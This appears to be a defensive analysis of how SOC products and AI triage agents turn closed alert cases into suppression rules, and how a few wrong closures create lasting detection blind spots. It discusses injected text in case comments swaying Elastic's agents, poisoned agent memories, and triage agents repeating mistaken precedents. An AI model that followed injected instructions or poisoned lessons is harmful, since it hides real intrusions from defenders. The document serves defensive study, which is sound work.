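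Some products create a rule from a single analyst decision, without looking for a pattern. Trellix's *Marking an alert as a false positive* explains that an analyst can choose criteria when marking an endpoint alert, and the product then applies the mark to other matching alerts, including future ones. For alerts about exploits (attacks that use a software flaw), the mark covers only existing alerts by default, and the analyst has to clear a checkbox to include future ones. Administrators, senior analysts and investigators can all mark alerts. The same person judges the alert and creates the rule in one step, so there is no separate approval for an auditor to check.

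Palo Alto Networks' *Handle False Positive Alerts* documents a playbook, an automated sequence of response steps, that uses the fields of a false-positive alert to create an exclusion, an exception or an allow-list entry for a file. A team that runs this playbook on every false-positive alert turns closures into rules, even though no component studies past cases. The team's settings determine how much the playbook does on its own.

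Analysts can also write exclusions by hand while they investigate an incident. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Add an alert exclusion rule*, the product then hides matching alerts and leaves them out of incidents and search results. If an incident contains only excluded alerts, the product changes its status to "Resolved - False Positive". A rule can therefore create closures, and a tuning process that counts false positives without checking who or what recorded them could mistake these closures for new evidence in favour of the rule.

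Microsoft Sentinel's automation rules, which an analyst can build from one harmless incident, also belong on the auditor's list. The analyst can extend such a rule to alerts from other detection rules, so one closure can affect detections that were not involved in the original case.

### Suppressions in plain language

Some systems store a learned rule as an English sentence and rely on an agent to interpret it. Red Canary's *Customizations* describes one such system. The company monitors its customers' networks and sends them reports of what it calls "threats". When customers close a threat as "Authorized, Non-testing behavior", they can explain why in a comment. Red Canary's software generalises these comments into "inferred instructions", such as one to suppress Zoom sign-ins from unmanaged devices.

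An inferred instruction first appears with the label "Needs Review" and has no effect until the customer approves and activates it. From then on, the Threat Review Agent consults it when deciding whether to suppress a new threat. The agent also reads instructions that customers write themselves, their answers to questions about their environment, and general notes. Before Red Canary activates a customer-written entry, other agents check whether it is appropriate and specific enough to act on.

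Red Canary limits what an instruction can do. The Threat Review Agent handles only threats in the category "Suspicious Activity", so it cannot suppress anything that Red Canary has classified as malicious or unwanted software. It reports a threat unless the customer's information justifies hiding it. Red Canary may also override an instruction when it has high confidence that the activity is a real threat. These limits protect well against an instruction that would hide known malware, but less well against an intruder who uses a stolen password, because that activity often looks merely suspicious until someone investigates it.

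A written instruction is easy to read but hard to test in advance. An engineer can back test a query, but what an instruction covers depends on how the agent interprets it each time. The best evidence of its effect is therefore the list of threats the agent has suppressed. By default, these threats trigger no notifications or automated actions and do not appear in reports, but customers can find them with a filter in the portal or through the API. Customers can also set up a notification for each suppressed threat, which seems sensible for the first weeks of any new instruction.

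For each suppression, the agent leaves a comment that explains the decision and links to the customization it used. An audit log shows who changed a customization, what they changed and when. Red Canary introduced customizations in January 2026 and inferred instructions in March, when the agent also began to explain its decisions not to suppress. In April, Red Canary added pages that list each agent's tasks and execution history. A customer that audited its settings in February would have found only instructions that people had written, and would need to check again for inferred ones.

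### An agent that edits the rule file

Many security teams manage detection rules like program code. They keep each rule as a text file in a shared repository, submit changes as pull requests for others to review, and use software to test and deploy the result. *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow*, a published runbook, adds an AI agent that reads closed cases, edits the rule file and opens the pull request.

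The runbook has no byline, but its website belongs to the GitHub account dandye, which also publishes *ADK Runbooks*, a collection for teams of agents. In *AI Runbooks for Google SecOps*, DanDye (2025) introduced an earlier collection from the same account on Google's security forum, which identifies the author as Google staff. Dan Dye therefore almost certainly wrote the workflow, though nothing suggests that Google offers it as a product. Dye described the earlier collection as a demonstration "not meant for production use" and said that much of the content came from Google's Gemini 2.5 model. Any of these runbooks is best treated as a rough draft that needs testing.

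The agent searches for cases from the past seven days that have comments and that analysts closed as normal behaviour, a false positive or authorised activity. From the comments, it extracts the name of the detection rule, the type of change and the values to exclude. In the runbook's example, one comment about an employee's use of the remote-access program ScreenConnect leads to an exclusion for that program, user and machine. The pull request contains a link to the case, the analyst's justification, the change and its expected effect on false positives. A separate weekly job looks for rules with a false-positive rate above 70% and opens pull requests for those whose past cases contain tuning feedback.

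Software then checks the rule's syntax, tests it on sample events and back-tests it over 30 days. Under the runbook, a detection engineer reviews the implementation, the head of the SOC considers the operational effect, and a security architect must approve high-risk changes. However, the sample deployment file contains no approval step and releases whatever reaches the repository's main branch. The repository's settings determine whether a change needs approval, so the auditor needs to inspect them as well as the written procedure. The runbook's sample dashboard lists 12 of 15 weekly changes as automated and three as pending review, but doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the 12.

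Teams should also check the tests before relying on them. The sample file uses a GitHub field called "changed_files" to identify the rule to test, but in a pull request that field contains the number of changed files, not their names. Anyone who copies the file unchanged may see the test fail, or possibly pass without checking the edited rule.

Once those faults are fixed, the workflow leaves an unusually good record. The repository keeps each version of the rule, and the pull request links the change to the closure that prompted it. An auditor can list recent tuning changes with one search of the repository's history.

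*Tuning Rules in Google Security Operations Using Gemini and MCP Servers* (David-French, 2025), also by a Google employee, demonstrates a similar way to edit rules with Gemini and GitHub. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets language models use outside tools. French presented the work as a proof of concept and did not describe past closures as its input. Such a setup has most of the parts needed to learn from closures, so an auditor who finds one should also check whether it can read case records.

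### Closures that influence later verdicts

Other systems use past closures without writing a detection rule. Elastic's own security team uses three agents for this. When a detection rule raises an alert, a query collects the closed cases from the past 30 days that involved the same rule. The Pattern Finder agent reads their closing reasons, summaries and comments, and the verdicts agents gave at the time. It is prompted to treat the analyst's closing reason and summary as the truth.

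The Pattern Finder then reports what percentage of past cases were benign or false positives, describes recurring users and machines, and recommends a severity. A second agent uses this report and its own searches to reach a verdict, and a third writes a summary for the case and for Slack. Elastic says verdicts matched analysts' closing reasons 60% of the time before it added this history and other context, and 92% of the time afterward.

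The agents can rely on a past case once it is closed, without anyone approving it first. The Slack message includes a button called "Close Case: AI Correct", which assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes and closes it. The next time the same rule fires, the Pattern Finder can treat that case as one that an analyst judged, even though the analyst may only have clicked a button. The 30-day limit provides some protection, because a single wrong closure stops influencing the agents after that unless later closures repeat the mistake.

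Elastic gave the Pattern Finder no tools and says this ensures that injected content cannot override its behaviour. The lack of tools limits what a hijacked agent could do, but a false or misleading comment can still change the report that the Pattern Finder passes to the next agent, which does have tools.

Each case keeps the agents' verdict and confidence next to the analyst's closing reason, which makes disagreements easy to count. The written summary is a less reliable record because the agents may replace it if a new alert joins the case before an analyst takes it. The second agent's report includes a suggestion for tuning the detection rule, so an engineer who follows it could turn the case history into an explicit exclusion.

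Elastic's customers can use a related feature, the *Alert analysis workflow*, which gathers context that includes how similar alerts were closed, sends it to a language model, and adds the resulting verdict to the alert as a note. Elastic suggests using this workflow in version 9.5 to classify and close false positives, with each customer choosing how much to automate. The workflow appears on the product's Workflows page only if someone turns on a setting to show managed workflows and has permission to read them, so an auditor who checks only the default page could miss it.

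Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, formerly called the Phishing Triage Agent, learns from analysts' feedback only when they choose to teach it. The agent investigates supported alerts in Defender, resolves those it considers false positives, and leaves incidents with true positives open for an analyst. Analysts who disagree with a verdict can change it and explain why. Microsoft says the explanation goes only into an audit record unless the user selects "Use this feedback to teach the agent".

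A user who selects that option can preview the "lesson" the agent would draw from the explanation. The software checks whether the lesson is relevant to the alert and whether it conflicts with earlier feedback. If the user saves it, the agent uses the lesson as supporting evidence when it triages similar alerts. Microsoft recommends specific feedback, such as naming the one company whose file-sharing emails are legitimate, and warns against vague phrases such as "authorized providers". The agent can learn lessons only for email and collaboration alerts, although it also triages some cloud and identity alerts.

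The approval step has a weakness, because the same analyst can write, preview and save a lesson. Anyone with at least the agent's permissions can teach it, but only a Security Administrator can reject feedback. A wrong lesson may therefore stay in use after another analyst has noticed it. The feedback page shows the original comment, the lesson, its author, the date, the related alert and whether the lesson is in use. Removing the agent deletes all this feedback, so anyone investigating a suspicious lesson would need to copy the record beforehand.

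The agent also resolves incidents as false positives, and Sentinel's tuning insights may use these closures because they look for entities in incidents with that label. Microsoft's documentation of the insights does not distinguish between closures by people and by agents. A company that uses both features should check whether an agent's verdicts alone can lead to a recommended exclusion.

Even two agents from the same vendor can treat feedback differently. Microsoft's *Data security alert triage agent generally available* (2025) announced a triage agent for Purview Insider Risk Management, which looks for risky activity by people inside an organisation. Users can report a wrong priority, but the feedback goes to Microsoft and "is not used for agent memory". Microsoft had also temporarily disabled custom instructions and promised to restore them in 2026. The notice expired in March 2026,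 so an auditor should confirm how the agent works now.

### Feedback, trained models and similar features

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button gives an auditor little evidence of what a product learns. In Splunk Enterprise Security, the triage agent recommends a disposition but never changes a case's fields. Splunk says that feedback on a recommendation directly informs how the agent handles similar findings. It does not explain where the agent keeps that information or whether a customer can inspect and delete it, though it should be able to answer both questions.

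Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes the same kind of buttons and says feedback helps refine the model's classification of threats. The agent's listed sources include searches, threat intelligence, and the case's tags and priority, but not the dispositions of earlier cases. Tags could still carry past judgements if a team uses labels such as "known scanner". Customers have to enable the relevant logging themselves to get an audit trail of the agent's investigations.

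Providers can also learn from many more closures than one customer has. Microsoft Defender Experts, a service in which Microsoft's analysts investigate incidents for other organisations, compares each new incident with the outcomes of earlier investigations. ShailyGoel (2025) explains in *How Microsoft Defender Experts uses AI to cut through the noise* that the system calculates a similarity score and marks an incident as noise if it resembles past false positives. An analyst then reviews everything marked as noise. ShailyGoel reports that the system triages half of all noise with 100% precision. That figure presumably has the same gap as Expel's, because it relies on the reviewing analysts to recognise attacks.

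Similarly, CrowdStrike says that it trained its triage agent, Charlotte AI, on millions of decisions by its managed detection service. This resembles the retrained classifier from the first section, so it is useful to ask such a provider whether the customer's own closures enter the training data and how the provider corrects wrong verdicts.

Some tuning features have no documented connection to closures. Anvilogic's *Automated Detection Tuning* advertises agents that recommend allow-list changes for noisy alerts, which a customer can apply with one click. Anvilogic mentions analyst feedback elsewhere in its description but does not say these recommendations come from past dispositions. They may depend on frequency alone, as the Falco tuner's exceptions seem to. Google's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent* describes an agent that drafts new detection rules from threat reports, tests existing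 coverage with simulated events, and asks a person to approve each draft. The agent has no documented role in silencing detections.

The table applies the four questions to the systems that have a documented link to closures or analyst feedback.

| System | What it reads | What it produces | Who approves | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sentinel tuning insights | Incidents closed as false positives | A suggested exclusion for an entity | The engineer who edits the rule | The new line in the query |
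| Sumo Logic Insight Trainer | 60 days of closed insights | Entities to exclude and new severities | The engineer who makes the change | The changed rule |
| Trellix false-positive marking | One marked alert | A rule for matching alerts | The person who marks the alert | The rule's criteria |
| Palo Alto Networks playbook | The fields of a false-positive alert | An exclusion, exception or allow-list entry | Depends on how the team sets up the playbook | The new exclusion, exception or entry |
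| Red Canary inferred instructions | Comments on threats closed as authorised | A plain-language suppression | The customer | An audit log, and a comment on each suppressed threat |
| *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* | Closed cases with comments | A pull request that changes a rule | Named reviewers, if the repository requires them | The pull request, the linked case and all versions of the rule |
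| Elastic's internal agents | 30 days of closed cases for the same rule | A verdict and a summary | Nobody approves the history; an analyst closes the new case | Verdict fields and the latest summary |
| Microsoft Security Alert Triage Agent | Feedback on email and collaboration alerts | A lesson in the agent's memory | The user who saves the lesson | The feedback page, until someone removes the agent |
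| Microsoft Purview triage agent (late 2025) | Feedback on alert priority | A report to Microsoft, with no agent memory | No lesson to approve | Ask Microsoft |
| Splunk triage agent | Ratings and reasons from analysts | Different handling of similar findings | No separate approval documented | Steps of each investigation; ask Splunk about stored feedback |

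## How a few manipulated closures become a lasting blind spot

Suppose the invented company has a detection rule that raises an alert when an account copies more than 1,000 files from a server within an hour. An intruder steals the password of r.novak, who joined the finance team a week ago, and copies files on three evenings, raising an alert each time. The first analyst knows that new staff often take over files from a predecessor, and mistakenly closes the alert as a benign positive with the comment "new starter, moving files". The next two analysts read that comment and wrongly close their alerts the same way.

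The tuning process selects the three closures as evidence because they are recent and marked benign. The server, the hour and the number of files differ between the alerts, and only the account is the same in all three, so the proposed condition contains only the account. A reviewer sees three matching verdicts and a sensible comment, and approves the exclusion. Once the company applies it, the detection rule ignores r.novak, and the intruder using that account can copy any number of files from any server at any hour without setting off the rule.

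The first analyst judged only one evening's activity, but the exclusion covers every future evening, even though a real file move would have ended within days. None of the later steps included another check of the account's activity.

These closures came from an honest mistake. An attacker can produce the same record by deceiving an analyst or a triage agent, or by taking over an account that has permission to close cases. The tuning process can't distinguish between these, since each produces a benign disposition under the name of someone entitled to record it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes the same problem with forged entries in the memories of AI agents. The study tested one defence that looks for unusual entries and one that uses a cryptographic signature to prove which component wrote an entry. Both failed when an attacker controlled a component with permission to write,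 because the forged entries looked ordinary and had valid signatures. A signature on a closure would likewise prove who closed the case, but not that the verdict was right.

### How few closures it takes

Suppose the company's process proposes an exclusion when an entity has at least three closures under a detection rule and at least 90% of them are benign. The account r.novak has no history, so three benign closures are enough. If analysts had confirmed one earlier alert about the account as a true positive, three benign closures would bring the benign share to only 75%, and it would take nine to reach 90%. In general, an entity with one or more true positives needs nine benign closures for each of them.

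A single recognised attack therefore triples the requirement. But new staff, new machines and newly installed programs have no recognised attacks on record, and an intruder's own tools are usually new to the record too.

The process can reach this result even when the detection rule is nearly always right. Say the file-copying rule raised 20 alerts in the past year, all of them correct. Analysts confirmed 17 as true positives, all about other accounts. The other three are the ones about r.novak, which the company's record wrongly lists as benign. Because the process counts r.novak's closures separately, its count is three closures, 100% benign. If it counted all closures under the rule together, only 15% would be benign, and it would take 153 benign closures to offset the 17 true positives. But under a noisy detection rule, counting that way would let almost any entity qualify, including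 one that nobody had ever investigated. The small numbers are realistic, since two false positives were enough for the exclusion in romarsia's Sentinel example.

Three harmless alerts in a row are weak evidence even if every verdict is correct. If 63% of an account's alerts were attacks, there would still be a 5% chance that three in a row were harmless.

Requiring three closures also protects less against mistakes when the second and third analysts read the first one's comment. If analysts wrongly dismiss one attack in 20 and each decides independently, they will dismiss three attacks in a row once in 8,000 times. If the first comment leads each later analyst to repeat the mistake half the time, this will happen once in 80 times.

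A long harmless history can outweigh confirmed attacks. An account with 90 benign closures and ten true positives is still at 90%, so the process would propose excluding it even though intruders had used it ten times. If the process reads only the last 90 days, it also loses track of older attacks. An attack that raised the requirement to nine benign closures drops out of the count on the 91st day, and three are enough again.

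A company may not notice these faults, because a counting rule like this one is right most of the time. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite figures from one SOC where 0.01% of alerts came from real attacks and 49% were correct matches on activity with a business reason. When attacks are that rare, nearly every entity with three benign closures is harmless, so someone who checks a random sample of learned exclusions will probably find nothing wrong.

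### Why the error lasts

Without the exclusion, the company would have had a good chance of discovering its mistake. If analysts recognise half of such attacks, the chance that they miss all of the next five is about 3%. If they recognise the next one, the benign share for r.novak falls from 100% to 75%, which is below the limit, and the process no longer proposes the exclusion. With the exclusion in force, five more evenings of copying produce no alerts and therefore no closures, so the three wrong verdicts remain the only evidence about the account and still support the rule.

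People soon notice a rule that hides too few alerts, because they have to close the ones that get through, but they don't see the alerts that an overly broad rule hides. Evidence that a rule is too broad can still come from elsewhere, for instance when another detection catches an intruder the rule had hidden or a customer finds the company's files for sale. Someone then has to connect that discovery to a rule that a colleague approved months earlier.

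Some suppression rules resolve alerts after they appear and can close the resulting cases as harmless, as Palo Alto Networks' exclusions can. If the tuning process counts those cases, each further attack that the rule hides adds evidence for keeping the rule.

Companies rarely publish their exclusions, so it is hard to know how long they last in practice. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran measured this in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Over nine years and 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the rules whose exclusions changed, 86% ended up narrower than they began. They estimated that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after being added, accounting for those that were not yet three years old when the observations ended.

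In December 2022, for example, a maintainer excluded machine accounts from a rule about deleted or disabled scheduled tasks because Microsoft Defender upgrades kept triggering alerts. The researchers consider the change sound and proportionate, but neither the rule nor the repository includes guidance on when to reconsider it. Someone who wants to get rid of a noisy alert can add an exclusion in a minute, but removing one requires finding out why it exists, whether the reason still applies, and whether anything now depends on it.

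Exclusions matter most when they are in the only rule for an attack technique, and 84 of the 329 techniques in the collection have only one rule. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no sign that these exclusions had shorter lives than the rest, as they would if maintainers revisited them sooner.

This evidence covers exclusions that people wrote by hand for a public collection, and many of the old ones are no doubt still correct. The researchers' automatic test for spotting exclusions was also wrong in about one in six detections in a hand-checked sample. Learned rules could fare better, since a program can easily repeat its count every week. But if an exclusion produces no new closures, the program would count the same old closures each time until they passed out of its window, and then it would have no evidence at all.

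An old exclusion can also benefit attackers who had nothing to do with the closures behind it. Of the SigmaHQ exclusions based on a file path, 64.1% would apply to any program with the right filename, which a user without special privileges can choose. Another 33% name protected locations, where an attacker would first need write privileges.

### One mistake counted several times

In the example, three analysts each made a hasty decision, but one human mistake may be enough when a triage agent can close cases. Suppose an analyst wrongly closes only the first alert about r.novak. When the second alert arrives, the agent looks up past cases, finds that closure, and closes the alert as benign. For the third, it finds two precedents and does the same. The tuning process now has the three closures it requires, although a person judged the activity only in the first case. Requiring more closures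 would delay the exclusion but not prevent it, as long as the agent kept following its precedents.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned agent memories, separates two effects. In persistence, the original false entry stays in memory and the agent keeps retrieving it. In propagation, the agent writes the false content into new entries or into old ones that had been sound. If a team discovers the analyst's mistake, correcting that closure ends the persistence. But the agent's two closures remain in the record and could lead it to close a fourth alert.

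Double counting can also happen without an agent. If one case contains three alerts about r.novak and the process counts alerts rather than cases, an analyst meets the requirement by closing the case once.

### Elastic's agent without tools

Elastic gives its Pattern Finder, the agent that summarises past cases, no tools, and claims that this "ensures that the behavior cannot be overridden by injected content".

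The claim is sound for actions, but the Pattern Finder can write a misleading report without any tools. Its language model receives comments from past cases and details of the current event together with its instructions. Elastic's post describes no test of whether the agent resists the kind of injected text that swayed a model in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment.

Even if the agent resisted every injected instruction, a false closure would still mislead it. The agent is prompted to treat analysts' verdicts as the truth, so it would be following its genuine instructions if it reported the three closures of r.novak's alerts as harmless.

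The wrong closures would barely show in the overall percentages. In Elastic's example, a detection rule fired 50 times and produced 48 false positives, or 96%. If three of those 48 were really attacks, the correct figure would be 90%, and the rule would still look noisy. The individual cases would probably do more harm. The agent's prompt includes instructions to look for recurring users and link to any case with exactly the same type of activity, so a fourth alert about r.novak would bring up the three wrong closures as its nearest precedents.

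Elastic's feedback loop could make this worse. When an analyst closes a case as a false positive after an agent called it suspicious, the agents can later read the analyst's notes to learn why they were wrong. In Elastic's example, the Pattern Finder found that it had been rating harmless activity too severely. If an agent had rightly called r.novak's first alert suspicious and a deceived analyst had overruled it, the agents would learn to treat a correct verdict as a mistake. Elastic's 92% accuracy figure would not reveal the error, because cases where the agent and analyst are wrong in the same way count as successes.

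Other parts of the design help more in this example than the missing tools do. The agent that reaches the verdict makes its own queries and prioritizes an investigation guide that detection engineers write for each rule. The system also looks up each user in Elastic's personnel records and flags anyone who joined in the past 90 days. That would flag r.novak and give the agents a reason for suspicion that does not depend on past closures.

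### The nearest experiments

A search of research preprints found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which manipulated closures produced a rule. The search did not cover news reports or companies' own accounts of incidents, so a real case may well have been reported. Standard tests are also unlikely to reveal the problem. The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* found that none of the benchmarks it reviewed for language models in security work directly measures how accurately a model triages real alerts or how well an analyst's tools withstand injected text.

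The closest experiments date from 2006 and concern programs that wrote detection signatures automatically. Defenders then worried about worms, which copy themselves between machines faster than a person can analyse them. A program called Polygraph collected one pool of suspicious network traffic and another of harmless traffic. It built a signature for the worm from strings of bytes that were common in the first pool and rare in the second. A tuning process does much the same with the two classes reversed.

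Polygraph's creators had reported that it still worked when 80% of the suspicious pool was ordinary traffic that had got in by accident. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) tested what happened when an attacker added the noise deliberately. They rebuilt Polygraph from its published description, because the software was not public, and simulated a worm that sent one or two decoys with each real attack. Each decoy resembled the attack it accompanied but lacked the few bytes the attack needed to work. Polygraph often built its signatures around what an attack shared with its own decoy, and those signatures did not help it recognise other copies of the worm.

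Polygraph could produce three types of signature. One required a set of strings, one required strings in a certain order, and one added up a score. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the first two types missed the worm and the third flagged more than 1% of harmless traffic, a rate they considered too high for a signature that blocks connections. They ran two groups of tests, which used different text in the decoys, and included five copies of the worm in each run.

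| Decoys per attack | Share of the pool that was noise | All three types failed, first group (45 runs) | All three types failed, second group (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 44.4% | 20% |
| Two | 67% | 62.2% | 85% |

Both noise levels were below the 80% that Polygraph was supposed to tolerate. Like a retrained classifier, a tuning process may cope with scattered mistakes but fail against a smaller number of deliberately chosen wrong closures.

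In these tests the suspicious pool contained traffic that did not belong there. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed that an attacker can mislead the learner even when every label is correct. In its first scenario, the signature requires every string common to all the worm samples, and each copy of the worm initially carries 400 unnecessary strings. Because every sample contains these strings, the learner includes them in the signature, and the worm escapes by leaving one out. When the learner removes that string from the signature, the worm leaves out another. The signature catches nothing until the learner has collected 400 samples.

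In the second scenario, each unnecessary string appears in a given copy with probability p. With α such strings and s samples, the learned signature is expected to miss a share of 1 − p^(αp^s) of new copies. With 400 strings and p = 0.995, a signature based on 200 correctly labelled samples would still miss about 52% of them.

Newsome and colleagues then modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with the learner monitoring 1,000 addresses. The learner needed five samples to produce a correct signature for a worm that varied its content but was not designed to mislead it, and that worm infected 4,990 machines before the signature stopped it. The worm that dropped its strings one at a time infected 330,000, and the one with random strings infected 305,000. The model assumed that every new signature reached all machines instantly, so a real learner would probably have done worse.

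The same mechanism applies to closures. When a program keeps only what all its examples have in common, anyone who influences the examples also influences the condition. The worm's extra strings made the signature too narrow, but a wrong closure tends to make an exclusion too wide, as the three closures from WS-212 did for the inventory account.

Correctly labeled closures can create the same blind spot. Suppose that r.novak really had moved files on three evenings. Analysts would have been right to close all three alerts, and the process would have proposed the same exclusion. With that exclusion in place, an intruder who stole the password a month later would not have triggered the detection.

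The percentages do not carry over to tuning rules. The experiments involved byte strings in network traffic, and no reviewer checked Polygraph's signatures for anything odd. But the learner in the outbreak model kept getting new samples, because a worm that evaded its signature still reached monitored addresses, where a separate, reliable check identified it. A tuning process gets no such sample from an intruder who benefits from an exclusion. Newsome and colleagues also assumed that the learner kept its old samples, and warned that an attacker could otherwise stop it from ever reaching a correct signature. Many tuning processes do not meet this assumption because they discard old closures.

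### The 3CX compromise

In March 2023, many organisations mistook a real attack through 3CX's telephone application for a false positive. More than 600,000 companies use the application. According to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, the attack began when a 3CX employee installed a tampered copy of old trading software. The intruders then compromised the systems on which 3CX built the application, and customers received malicious code in official installers and updates.

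TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that the security company SentinelOne saw a sharp rise in detections of the app from 22 March. SentinelOne's product blocked the app automatically for about a week. Some customers asked about this on 3CX's forum, where moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told them to contact that company.

3CX's management made the same mistake. Its chief executive, Nick Galea, said in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that security products often flagged this kind of telephone software, so the company did not take the warning very seriously. It uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus engines. None reported a virus, and 3CX took no further action until CrowdStrike published its findings on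 29 March. As in the r.novak example, earlier false alarms made the real alert look false too, and a second check that could have corrected the mistake seemed to confirm that the alert was false.

Fortinet, another security vendor, writes that many organisations then set poorly scoped exceptions for the application in their security products. It names none of them, gives no figure, and uses the episode to promote its own product. But Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON’s supply chain attack* twice told readers not to create exceptions for the alerts, which suggests that some were tempted to. In all these accounts, people made the decisions. None of the accounts mentions a product that derived an exception from past closures, or identifies an organisation where an exception let the attack through.

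Fortinet's analysis also shows why the scope of an exception mattered. In its test, installing the application raised an alert because the program opened a network port, which the legitimate version also does. Fortinet considers an exception for that detection safe. The malicious code waited seven days before fetching its final component, and a different detection fired when that component tried to connect to the attackers' server. A company that had excluded only the first detection would still have received the second alert, while one that had excluded the whole program would have had its exception in place for up to a week by then.

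## Choosing which closures may count as evidence

The tuning process could only count benign dispositions, so it gave all three closures about r.novak the same weight, even though the first analyst had checked nothing and the other two had relied on that analyst's comment. To separate a sound closure from a hasty one, a process also needs a record of who or what closed the case, what evidence they examined, and whether anyone checked the verdict.

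### What a closure record needs

| Field | What it should contain | The first closure about r.novak |
|---|---|---|
| Closer | The person, agent or rule that reached the verdict, and whether they entered it by hand, with a button or in bulk | An analyst, by hand |
| Evidence | The searches, what each one returned, and the fact that explains the activity | "New starter, moving files"; no searches |
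| Disposition | A label with a fixed definition, with "undetermined" among the choices | Benign positive |
| Check | Who investigated again, and whether they already knew the first verdict | Nobody |

A benign closure that is missing any of these can stay in the case history, but no rule should be based on it. A true positive should count against a rule even if it is poorly documented, because wrongly keeping an alert does little harm.

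The evidence field is the hardest to fill. "New starter, moving files" was a guess, whereas a request from r.novak's manager to move those folders would have been evidence. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) note in *‘Give Me Structure’* that junior analysts rely mainly on tacit knowledge and that analysts often can't explain why they classified an incident as they did. They tested a remedy with ten analysts at a commercial SOC, who worked on 200 alerts. Some followed a set process in which they checked whether the alert was relevant, what other alerts surrounded it, what the affected machine had been doing, and whether anything suggested a successful attack. These analysts were 2.5 times more likely to assess an alert correctly. The experiment was small, and the analyst who set the correct answers had apparently also helped to design the process, so the true effect may be smaller. Still,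 the same four questions would make a good form for the evidence field.

Analysts need to record the evidence when they close the case because the logs may be deleted later. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied alerts at a supercomputing centre in Illinois that deletes its connection logs after two years. A rule can easily stay in use longer than that. In the public rule collection that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined, a maintainer exempted the Windows program taskhostw.exe from a password-theft rule in November 2021. The message with the change was "fix: FPs noticed with Aurora", which does little to help a later reviewer decide whether the exemption is still necessary.

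Some facts never reach a log. The most persistent "attacker" at the supercomputing centre, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a SOC member had set up. Even with help from two of the centre's analysts, the researchers couldn't determine the cause of 24% of 14.4 million alerts. If a team records hardly any closures as undetermined, its analysts are probably guessing.

Failed attacks also need their own label. In November 2021, an intruder broke into a database server at the centre. About a month earlier, the same address had scanned the network on five days and raised five alerts. If someone had closed those alerts as benign because no damage followed, a tuning process would have had five benign closures for the intruder's address.

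### How often people and agents miss attacks

Nobody knows the right answer for many real alerts, so most measured error rates come from simulations. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon Web Services test of investigation agents, estimates that experienced analysts working under time pressure detect 85 to 90% of real incidents. The paper attributes this estimate to operational data that it does not publish.

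*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), an older laboratory study, found higher miss rates. Its 51 participants, mostly from a university, judged simulated alerts about sign-ins from two distant cities. On average, they missed 22% of the real attacks when half the alerts were false and 31% when 86% were false, a difference that could be due to chance. They spent only 16 to 21 seconds on each alert, so professionals may well do better. But some participants missed no attacks and one missed 71%, which suggests that when one person closed all the cases in a history, the closures may reflect that person more than the alerts.

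Begimher and colleagues' agent missed 14 of 475 simulated attacks, or 2.9%. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results for five common agent designs. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and searched a live SIEM for evidence about 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack. The best design, which made a few searches and decided in one pass, dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst, which wrote and answered its own checking questions before deciding, dismissed 70.2%.

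Many of these mistakes followed searches that found nothing. Across the five designs, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without retrieving any records, and 211 of them, or 18.4%, were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so these dismissals were no more reliable than dismissing alerts at random. A closure record should therefore distinguish between a search that found a harmless explanation, one that found nothing, and one that failed to run. Tsegai and colleagues built a sixth design, AIDA, that records this distinction in a ledger whose entries nobody can overwrite. AIDA may dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of harmless activity or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing it. It made an average of 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation.

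AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, but this figure is hard to generalise because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. Someone who escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA. AIDA also missed four of the five alerts from the less common stages of the attack. Its result in a second scenario with more varied attacks is more encouraging, since it missed one of about 20.

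Miss rates range from 3% to 70%, so a team can't rely on a figure from elsewhere and has to test its own analysts and agents on cases with known answers. The test should measure the share of attacks they miss. When attacks are rare, the share of dismissals that are correct is high almost regardless of skill, and at the supercomputing centre only 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks. Even if every closure were correct, the closures would not cover every attack, because four of the centre's 11 successful attacks in the period raised no relevant network alert.

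### Elastic's rise from 60% to 92%

Elastic measures its agents' correctness by how often they agree with its analysts' closing reasons. This rate rose from 60% to 92% after the agents received more context.

At 60%, analysts had stopped reading the agents' summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than triaging the case by hand. The design solved this problem. It fetches the added context with ordinary queries, which are faster and cheaper than an agent, and divides the work among three agents, which cost less than one agent with many skills. Analysts must give a reason when they close a case, so Elastic can compare every case without giving them extra work. Once the summaries were reliable enough to be useful, Elastic added a one-click "Close Case: AI Correct" button, which analysts can use even from a phone.

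The rise in agreement shows that the agents now predict analysts' closing reasons much better, and engineers can look for faults in the cases where agents and analysts still disagree. But the agreement rate doesn't measure how many attacks the agents miss. On Elastic's example rule, 48 of 50 alerts were false positives, so an agent that always answered "false positive" would agree with the analysts 96% of the time without investigating anything. Elastic does not compare its agents with such a baseline, or report how many cases it measured and how many were attacks.

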